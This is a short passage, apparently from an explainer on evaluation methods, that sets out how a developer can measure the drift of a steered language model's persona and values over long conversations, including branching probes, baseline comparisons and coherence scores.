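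The opening messages should vary, because a single one can produce an unusual first answer and distort the measurement of drift. The developer should also check that the simulated users keep pushing in the assigned direction. At several points, the developer can copy the conversation and ask there whether the woman should resign, which leaves the original undisturbed. The ordinary answers still need to be scored, because Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described their persona correctly when asked, even as it faded from the rest of the conversation.

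For every turn, the report should give each value's distance from its target, the same figures for the unsteered model, and scores for coherence and repetition. It should also give the share of conversations in which the final recommendation still fits the profile. Ten turns are enough to catch a drop like Qwen's, but testing a product that people use for weeks also requires some much longer conversations.
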